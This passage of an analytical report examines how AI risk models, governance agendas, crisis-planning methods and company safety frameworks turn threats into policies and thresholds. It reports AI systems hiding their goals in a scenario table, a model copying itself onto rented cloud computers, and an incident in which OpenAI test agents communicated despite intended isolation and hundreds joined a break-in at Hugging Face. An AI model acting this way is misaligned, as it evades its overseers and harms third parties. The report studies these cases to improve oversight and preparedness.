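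A risk model can avoid false precision by giving no numbers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out several routes to catastrophe but assigns no probabilities, so that readers can see the assumptions without mistaking the model for a forecast. It still uses symbols, and defines a gap as AI's capability minus people's capability to control it. These quantities have no units, so nobody can calculate the gap or find out that an estimate of it was wrong. Ordinary words have the same problem. Two officials can agree that a risk is "serious" when one means 1 per cent and the other means 20 per cent, and the best strategy in the payoff table differs between those figures.

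The best argument for numbers, given by Murray and colleagues, is that specific figures let experts find out exactly where they disagree. This holds even when the figures are poor. If one engineer thinks the network limits in the worked example will fail 5 per cent of the time and another thinks 40 per cent, they know what to test next. If both had written that the limits were "fairly robust", they might never have discovered the disagreement.

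A risk model can mislead if people quote its result and forget its inputs. Anterola and colleagues estimate how much extra damage hackers would do with an AI model that can carry out a complete intrusion in a simulated company network. They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year, and supply most of the other inputs from their own judgement. They calculate that the company providing the model would have to cut misuse to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year. The $1 billion benchmark comes from Californian law, where it applies to a single incident, not a year's total.

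The 1.5 per cent target depends on an estimate for cybercrime that could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At those extremes, the target would be 7.5 or 0.75 per cent respectively. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and identify which conclusions it affects. The extra harm under public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range, but whether limiting access to approved customers would be safe enough depends on the assumptions.

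Their evidence on capability shows the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated intrusion, which no model had managed before 2026, in two out of ten attempts. This is good evidence that the model can sometimes do the task, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could be anything from about 3 to 56 per cent.

A number is therefore worth using when the conclusion drawn from it holds across the plausible range of inputs. Comparisons between safeguards often meet this condition, because an error in the damage figure affects all of them equally. Claims that a risk is below some limit meet it less often, because an error in any input can move the total past the limit. Analysts also have to vary the structure of the model. In the example of the clumsy and skilful systems, varying the separate inputs would not have revealed that two safeguards tend to fail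 together.

Anterola and colleagues also applied their method to biological weapons, but found the evidence too limited to support a defensible figure, so they identified what evidence was missing. Identifying these gaps is more useful to a government than an invented percentage or the word "serious", because it shows which studies to fund next.

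## From scenarios to research agendas, policies and crisis capabilities

Knowing which evidence is missing helps a funder only if someone turns each gap into a question that a particular team could answer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) contains about 400 such questions. Barnett and Scher work on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and believe that AI development on its present path is likely to end in catastrophe. Planning documents like theirs show how people move from identifying a threat to choosing an action, and which steps they skip.

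### A research agenda built on four courses

Barnett and Scher start from four courses the world might take. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries jointly build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and later use them. In the "US National Project", the US government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. In "Light-Touch", private companies continue to develop AI with little intervention. In "Threat of Sabotage", rival states keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate each course on four risks, including lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or a lasting authoritarian regime.

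| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The Halt has the lowest or tied for lowest rating on each of the four risks, so a reader who accepts the ratings can prefer it without deciding whether war is worse than misuse. But the ratings describe a Halt that countries have managed to set up. The table has no columns for two of the drawbacks Barnett and Scher list, which are that a Halt is "difficult to implement" and that it slows the benefits from AI. It also has no row for a failed attempt, such as one in which the United States stops and other countries carry on.

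Barnett and Scher openly favour the Halt, call the other three courses reckless, and devote most attention to questions about the Halt. They also list the premises that readers may reject, including that aligning AI with human intentions is a hard technical problem. Someone who expects alignment to be easy would lower the loss-of-control rating for the National Project, but its ratings for war and lock-in would still be high. The agenda marks some questions as relevant to all four courses, including trends in the computing power needed for frontier AI.

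Barnett and Scher label some questions as best suited to the US government or to AI developers, and others as too vague or too early to study. They concede that many of the questions are still a step or two away from being well-defined research projects.

### From one question to a draft treaty

One of the questions Barnett and Scher consider especially important is which computing power governments would have to monitor after a Halt began. The Halt is the proposed response to the threat that AI systems with goals nobody intended could disempower humanity. The easiest way to enforce it is through AI chips, because advanced training needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. Barnett and Scher want governments to monitor as few chips as is safe, partly because wide surveillance of computers would threaten privacy.

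They divide the question into smaller ones that researchers could study. How much more capable does a finished model become with extra training? If a little is enough to make it dangerous, even small groups of chips matter. How quickly do better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result? What share of the world's computing power is in gaming chips, and could people use those instead? The final study would combine the answers into a forecast and use it to set a rule for inspectors, such as a limit on a site's processing speed or electricity use.

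Two months later, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) listed 35 measures, graded how ready the technology for each one is, and marked which measures each of five governance plans would need. Fifteen get the top grade, meaning that no technological obstacle remains. Twelve need significant work, and eight lack even a working prototype. Governments could define limits on training compute immediately, for example, but chips with built-in features for monitoring their use are in the lowest group. Most of the plans need at least one measure from that group. Funders can use the table to see which technologies a halt would require that are not yet ready. The grades cover only technology, so espionage counts as fully ready regardless of any diplomatic damage it might cause.

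In November 2025 the team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

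If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would pass the lower limit in about a week but would need about two years to pass the upper one. The restriction on unmonitored chips therefore does much more to enforce the ban than to enforce the approval requirement.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They chose low limits because limits set too high could be disastrous, and the parties could revise the treaty's limits later. That is a defensible way to write a treaty when research is slow. It also means the limits are based on caution, and the smaller questions from May are still open.

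The chain from threat to limit is explicit, so readers can check what the limit fails to cover. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, each took about four or five times as much training compute as the draft would allow, and a ban on new training runs would not remove the copies people already have. Barnett and colleagues argue more generally that once dangerous systems exist, governments have to control how people run them, and limits on training matter less. Better algorithms would also make a model trained at the limit more capable every year, so the draft restricts some AI research. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

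### Three exercises for policymakers

The UK government recommends three exercises to departments that use its scenarios for 2030. We can illustrate them with an invented policy that would legally require AI developers to tell a government office within 72 hours of losing control of a system.

In *backcasting*, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the present. They might want an office that, by 2030, learns of every serious loss of control in time to act. The office would need trained staff and a law in force by 2029, a bill in Parliament by 2028, and a decision now about who will receive the reports. Officials also separate what the UK controls, such as the choice of office, from what it can only influence, such as whether the US government cooperates.

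The second exercise is a *stress test*, in which officials check how a policy would perform in each scenario. The scenario details in the next table come from the UK government, but the judgements about the reporting duty are illustrative.

| Scenario | How the reporting duty would perform | What would have to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | It works, but most reports concern small accidents, such as agents that delete emails. | Lighter rules for minor incidents |
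| Open Frontier | It largely fails. People run modified open models themselves, and Western rules have little hold over the leading Chinese systems. | Reports from cloud companies and operators of essential services, who would see the damage |
| Augmented Growth | It works well, because allies share safety standards and can compare reports. | A way to check whether other countries comply |
| Transformation Economy | It depends on goodwill. Two US companies supply most users, and the UK can't credibly threaten to exclude them. | An agreement with the US government |
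| Take-Off | It fails and may falsely reassure ministers. The leading system hides its goals, so its developer has nothing to report. | Independent detection, and intelligence from the United States |

As written, the duty works in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, where AI systems are mostly secure, and fails in the two scenarios with the lowest security scores. Reporting only that it worked in two of five scenarios would leave out this pattern. Officials can also use the test to find changes that help in more than one scenario. Reports from cloud companies and essential services could help in both Open Frontier and Take-Off, and an agreement with the US government would help in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Officials could start on both changes immediately. However, another analyst might fill in the table differently, and the exercise provides no way to settle the disagreement.

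In the third exercise, officials consider *shocks*, which the government divides into three types. A policy that everyone expects to work may fail, for instance because nobody can test a general-purpose system across all its uses. A trend may stop, for example if one AI company pulls so far ahead that the others can't catch up. Or something unexpected may happen. The government's example is a welcome one, universal support for industry safety standards. An office that had planned only for bad news might have no proposal ready if other countries suddenly wanted to share incident reports.

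### What departments have done with the scenarios

According to the UK government, departments have used the 2023 scenarios widely to test policies. It describes only one use in detail, by the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the framework to health and care. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it thought the important question was how the UK would deploy and govern such systems. It reinterpreted access, security, adoption and global cooperation for its field, and chose three of the five scenarios (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off). It then extended each further into the future and examined the effects on patients, staff and equity. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists, and used their answers to refine the scenarios.

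This adaptation made the scenarios more relevant to hospitals, but it also removed both futures in which AI progress slows. Hospitals would surely want to test their plans against one of these, Open Frontier, in which criminals use cheap open models to launch frequent cyberattacks that defenders struggle to stop. The published account describes the improved scenarios but doesn't mention any health policy that officials changed because of them.

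The government's general advice stops at a similar point. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports six recommended actions for departments, but they are mostly questions, such as which scenario is best for the UK and what officials would need to measure to know it was coming. Such questions can lead to a policy, but none of the six actions covers who would pay for it.

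### Working out what a government must be able to do

Officials can prepare for a crisis without settling on one scenario. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* gives the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. However likely this is, officials can work out who would notice, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down. The paper recommends that governments do this for a library of scenarios and see which response capabilities come up repeatedly.

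Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the United States once used for national emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. To avoid this, the researchers take four classes of threat (loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks) and describe each with its own three yes-or-no axes. For loss of control, the axes are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. Three axes give 2³ = 8 combinations, and the team looks for a scenario to fit each one, preferring the more severe where several fit. The full design therefore has 32 scenarios, although the paper elsewhere refers to 28 and to 29.

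A response capability consists of a function and a target. "Contain" is a function and "compute" is a target, so one capability is the power to cut an AI system off from its computers. The team lists 65 of these. For every scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call gates:

- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- *Deployable*: could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
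- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it, because nothing else could replace it?

The rater then scores the capability from 1 to 3 on both effectiveness and externalities, meaning the harm its use would cause. Suppose a rater considers cutting off compute in the copied-model scenario. The capability applies, nothing could replace it, and it would change the outcome, so it gets 3 for effectiveness. It would also interrupt service for innocent customers of the same cloud company, so it gets 2 for externalities. These ratings are invented, but the selection rules applied to them in the next table are the paper's own.

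| Rule | When a scenario counts in the capability's favour | Copied model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No-regret | It applies, is at least partly effective, and does no severe harm | Yes |
| Decisive-only | It changes the outcome and does no severe harm | Yes |
| Do-no-harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort | No |
| Load-bearing | It has no substitute and is at least partly effective | Yes |
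| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, in a scenario that threatens human survival | Only if the copied model poses such a threat |

A government picks the rule that matches its priorities and ranks capabilities by the share of scenarios that count in their favour under that rule. None of the rules uses the answer about deployability, so a capability that officials could improvise during a crisis may rank first. A government deciding what to fund in advance would have to remove such capabilities from the list.

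### The pilot

The researchers tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. They call the numbers illustrative and the ranking tentative. Mobilising institutions and taking joint action with other countries were the leading capabilities under most rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions met in one of the 28 scenarios (4 per cent). Containing an AI system's deployment met it in nine (32 per cent), the highest share of any capability. In the team's judgement, coordination is useful in nearly all scenarios but rarely stops a crisis by itself.

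The team also estimated how often governments would need a capability that they couldn't improvise. The figure was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, compared with 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. The difference is plausible, since most governments already have public health agencies and cybersecurity centres.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, partial preparation helps little in those scenarios. If a government had a 90 per cent chance of being able to use each capability, and the chances were independent, it would have all 12 only 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹²). Making one of them certain to be usable would raise this only to 31 per cent.

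The method probably exaggerates the problem. A capability counts as necessary if the response would fail without it or without other measures that depend on it, so almost any capability early in the chain of dependencies qualifies. The yes-or-no format also treats a slow or clumsy containment team as no team at all. If the researchers began with the capabilities they thought most important, the other 52 would be necessary less often. A government should take the figure as a reason to look for gaps in its response, but wait for more raters before relying on it.

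### Where plans lose the thread

Many plans fail after someone has identified a sensible action, often because nobody has the job of carrying it out. In the UK, every risk on the national register has a lead department that assesses it and makes sure that plans exist, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan: 2026 Implementation Report*. But the Cabinet Office discusses AI mainly among longer-term challenges. It led the 2026 review of the country's 23 response capabilities, yet according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, nobody is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments.

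The problem is wider than AI. In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy reported "a distinct lack of clarity" about which departments were responsible for which parts of national security. It found a gap between the strategy's commitments and the government's plans to deliver them, and doubted that the funding was adequate. It asked ministers to explain their target of spending 1.5 per cent of GDP on security and resilience by 2035. A department that can't tell whether an existing commitment is funded will struggle to fund a new one for a crisis that may never happen.

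The capability ratings are of little help in setting budgets. An action that requires only money and effort gets the lowest score for externalities, whether it costs £1 million or £1 billion. The researchers accept that their method ranks priorities but can't be used to allocate resources.

Plans also lose the connection between an action and the threat it is meant to reduce. In its passage on longer-term challenges, the Cabinet Office mentions cyberattacks and deepfakes, then promises to keep exploring the risks and building resilience. It does not say which AI threat this should reduce, or how. MIRI's draft treaty is easier to criticise because it states the purpose of each limit, so critics can find the cases that the limit misses.

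The government has a good example in its own pandemic planning. It had assumed the disease would be influenza, but after Covid-19 it broadened its plans to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. Each route creates different needs, such as ventilation for an airborne disease or clean water for one that spreads through sewage, so an official can trace every preparation back to a kind of outbreak.

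### Acting before agreeing on the odds

The paper on the pilot suggests that a government could act before it agrees on how likely a crisis is, or how much risk it will accept, if most selection rules keep producing the same ranking. The pilot's results support this less strongly than they seem to, because the rules overlap. Decisive-only and do-no-harm are both stricter versions of no-regret, and worst-case applies the load-bearing rule to fewer scenarios. A capability that is moderately effective, harmless and hard to replace will do well under all of these rules except decisive-only, the rule under which the ranking changed.

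The rankings also depend on which scenarios are in the library, since each one counts equally. The researchers checked their scenarios against the UK government's five futures and found that every scenario could occur in at least two, but they acknowledge that most fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn. An official who expects Slow Burn could reasonably object that many of these crises are unlikely.

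Cost does more than the choice of rule to determine whether people can act while they disagree. If a measure costs C a year and would prevent damage B in a crisis, it is worth buying when the yearly chance of that crisis is above

p = C / B

Officials who disagree about how likely a crisis is can still agree on low-cost preparations. Suppose, using invented figures, that naming a lead agency and keeping up contacts with AI companies costs £1 million a year and would save £1 billion in a crisis. This is worth the money if the annual chance of a crisis is above 0.1 per cent. If a permanent team able to shut down data centres costs £100 million a year and would save £2 billion, the chance must be above 5 per cent, and higher still if the team might shut down the wrong site. Officials who put the chance at 1 per cent and 20 per cent should both approve the lead agency and contacts, but they will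 disagree about the team. The pilot's main recommendations are low-cost measures: choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking which working relationships with AI companies and allies already exist.

Barnett and Scher make a similar claim about the Off Switch. They argue that people can support building the means to halt AI without agreeing on the danger from misaligned systems, because the same means would help against terrorism and war. This argument holds for modest steps, such as tracking shipments of new chips, but the full system would have much greater drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and the American lead, possibly expose secrets to foreign inspectors, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They argue that these drawbacks are worth accepting because even a 10 per cent chance of extinction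 would be unacceptable. Someone who put the chance at 0.01 per cent might still want to know where the chips are, but could reasonably refuse to put every large group of them under international inspection.

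## Thresholds set in advance, and what happened when they were reached

People who disagree about how likely a crisis is can still agree on what to do if a particular sign of it appears. An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated action once an AI system, or some measure of AI progress, reaches a stated threshold. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2045 can both accept a commitment that takes effect only when that happens. Leading AI companies have included if-then commitments in their safety frameworks since 2023, and some have now reached their own thresholds.

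### From a threat to a safeguard

To write an if-then commitment, a company starts with a threat model and works out which ability an AI system would need to cause the harm. It designs a test for that ability, decides which result counts as dangerous, and chooses a safeguard that would keep the risk acceptable. A mistake at any step can make the commitment useless. For example, if the test doesn't detect the ability in a model that has it, the company will treat a dangerous model as safe.

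Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), applies this reasoning to automated AI research. The table is based on the version that took effect in July 2026.

| Step | What the framework contains |
| --- | --- |
| Threat | Faster AI research could make every other danger, such as biological weapons or sabotage by AI systems, develop very quickly |
| Ability | AI that can fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically accelerate it |
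| Test and threshold | Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress is twice as fast for reasons that plausibly include automation |
| Safeguards | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, regular checks of the models' alignment, better internal searches for jailbreaks, and published risk reports with outside review |

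Progress counts as twice as fast if one year brings as much as Anthropic would otherwise expect in two. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9 (three times the computing power and three times the efficiency), a year at twice the pace multiplies it by 81. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, because that may not double progress. The pace must also be double the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

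Anthropic plans to adopt these safeguards whatever its competitors do. A separate column recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry. Under these recommendations, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that nobody, including its own chief executive and hackers backed by a major state, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also treat its evidence as suspect, since AI systems may have produced much of it. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations on its own. The safeguards it does plan would help it see what its AI systems are doing, but don't require it to slow down.

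### Biological weapons in 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. When the company was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could seriously help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. Because of this requirement, it released the model with stricter protections, including classifiers (separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers), rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and tighter security around the model itself.

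OpenAI faced the same uncertainty two months later with ChatGPT agent. *AI and Biological Risk* explains that OpenAI's framework uses two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The commitment worked, although most forecasters in the AI Digest's survey hadn't expected the company to need it so soon.

This is the best evidence in favour of if-then commitments. Both companies acted before anyone had proved the danger, and accepted that their classifiers would also block legitimate questions. But neither had to hold back a product for long, because the safeguards were ready.

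Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard eight days before it was needed for the release of Claude Opus 4. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees able to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the biological threat comes from large numbers of people getting round a model's restrictions, and that a jailbreak is more likely than a theft to make this possible. The argument is reasonable, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have accepted it if protecting against insiders had been easy.

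A safeguard can also fail even when the right threshold has been reached. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it had not noticed at the time. The company's framework now requires it to report such lapses, which makes them easier to learn from but doesn't prevent them.

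### The pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and removed its commitment to pause. PC Gamer quotes an earlier version, in which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old framework specified the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability. Under the new one, Anthropic is to report the risk and explain why the benefits justify it.

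Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In one, it has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, all its competitors with such models can make strong arguments that the models are safe, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. Neither situation covers a race in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is what the rewrite was meant to prepare for. Anthropic says it would strongly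 consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, argues that Anthropic has replaced hard commitments with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. It also credits Anthropic for dropping the promise openly rather than quietly breaking it later.

Other companies have loosened their promises too. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. They called this "moving goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks generally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes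 that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason for caution about their grades, but anyone can check the main charge against Anthropic by comparing the old and new texts.

### Anthropic reaches its research threshold

Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research twice in 2026 before reaching it. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Suppose good ideas became harder to find, and progress would have fallen to half its normal speed without AI, but AI kept it at normal speed. Anthropic would not count this, because the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway acceleration. But researchers would then depend on AI for half their progress, and might be no more able to check its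 work than if progress were accelerating.

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations thought they probably had not. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, as the wide range around METR's later estimate shows.

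*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what happened next through three versions of a stock market filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. According to the system card for its newest released model, dated 9 November, that model probably had not met the threshold.

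Measured results reflect research a company has already done, so a company that waits for them will act late. It is therefore sensible to count expected results too, but this makes the decision harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The forecasts for future models were among the material METR could not discuss.

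According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic completed one of its planned safeguards, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, on 6 October, almost three months early. On 30 November, the company went beyond its written plans. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes two further steps, a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model and a 14-day wait before a new model is allowed to help improve its successor.

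These steps could slow automated research more than anything in the table, but Anthropic chose them after reaching the threshold, and nobody could have predicted them from the framework. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers now need to slow down and legislation should set speed limits. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted.

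### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Company frameworks focus on what a developer must do before it releases a model, but a model can cause harm before then. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

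OpenAI's published framework addressed hacking ability better than it addressed harm caused during testing. The April 2025 version tracked hacking as a source of severe harm and listed the undermining of safeguards as a subject for further research. But a threshold for hacking ability is little help when the test of that ability causes the harm. OpenAI also needed a rule for stopping the test and a plan for warning the victim.

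OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On 30 November its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports. The pause came two months after the break-in, but the timing doesn't prove that the break-in caused it. A new rule tied to the assumption that failed would be clearer evidence that OpenAI had learned from the break-in. For example, OpenAI could promise that if any agent gets out of a test environment, the company will stop all tests of that kind until outside investigators have found out how.

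### The share of research that AI does

Anthropic's threshold depends on the speed of progress, whereas Sarma and colleagues suggest a trigger based on how much AI research is automated, set at more than half. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led, under human supervision, 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

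If the share kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would pass 50 per cent in February 2027. If it kept doubling every five or six weeks, it would pass 50 per cent by October 2026. Even on the slower path, the share would take only a year to rise from 1 per cent to the trigger. The hypothetical agency that needs 17 months' warning would therefore be too late even if it had started when the share was 1 per cent.

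The share also says little about speed. In the simplest model, the part that AI does takes no time and people do the rest as fast as before. If s is AI's share, progress then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

This gives 1.35 for a share of 26 per cent and 2 for a share of 50 per cent. In practice AI also makes people faster at their own part of the work, while a shortage of chips can slow everyone down, so the same share could correspond to very different speeds. Another weakness is that Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

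Sarma and colleagues want companies to track automation in standard formats that they could later share. They expect companies to be reluctant, since one that publishes such figures alone may help its competitors or attract regulators' attention. But outsiders who tried to infer the figures from indirect signs would be much less accurate.

### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a signal that doesn't depend on who does the research. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. *Perplexity* measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the correct token a probability of pᵢ at each of N places, then

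loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

If a model assigns probabilities of 50 and 12.5 per cent to the correct tokens at two places, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, where lower is better for both. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely options.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on private computer code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability would be about 50 per cent, but doesn't know what they will be.

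Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross the first one until they can monitor AI systems better. One possible milestone is a successor to the current monitoring method, which is to read a model's written reasoning. Unlike ordinary if-then commitments, these limits don't require a threat model, so they could protect people from dangers nobody has thought of. However, nobody can show that any particular limit is the right one.

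In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic, published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3 scores 149 with roughly the same loss. If developers agreed to limit only pretraining, they would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

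Companies' figures also aren't comparable, because each company tests its models on its own code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 12, but one splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1 and 0.75, so the second looks much closer to the limit. Developers could fix both problems by testing on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily prepare such a test.

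Cheating is harder to prevent. A company could stay within the limit by making its model look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that appears in real text. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted.

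Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a limit could slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability has grown 52 per cent as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It would probably do less, because companies would move staff and computing power to the stages without limits.

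Half speed would still help people who need time to improve monitoring. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal for this reason, although they prefer other ways of slowing down. The two companies disagree less than they seem to, since Pachocki already allows for other measurements. Enforcement is the more serious gap. The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply proposes evaluators embedded in the companies. Without an outside verifier, each company would decide for itself whether it had reached the limit.

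### Responses that belong to nobody

A company can keep every commitment in its safety framework and still leave other organisations unprepared when something goes wrong. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* finds that these frameworks concentrate on prevention, use triggers internal to one company, and treat each hazard separately. The frameworks have no explicit plan for a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or for a model that escapes but fails to improve itself.

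Companies have little reason to fill these gaps, because the company that slows down or keeps an emergency team on standby bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. A precise public trigger also limits what managers can do later. A trigger set too low causes false alarms that damage their credibility, and one set too high misses the harm. The paper cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped investing in prevention when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even though they wanted to cooperate. A perplexity limit could have the same problem, since nobody knows which level is dangerous.

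The paper proposes a public register of responses to scenarios. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a statement of what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the register would look for gaps and conflicts. Participants could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met. Before an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the filings would show whether the developer, the victim and the cloud provider each expected someone else to shut the agents down.

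Nuclear safety and public health already have parts of such a system, including a common scale for nuclear incidents and deadlines for reporting outbreaks. Those fields built their procedures over decades, often after disasters. The register is still only a proposal, and companies might file vague plans to protect their bonds. Exercises could expose some of that vagueness if the organisers made participants follow the plans they had filed.

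### Learning or retreat

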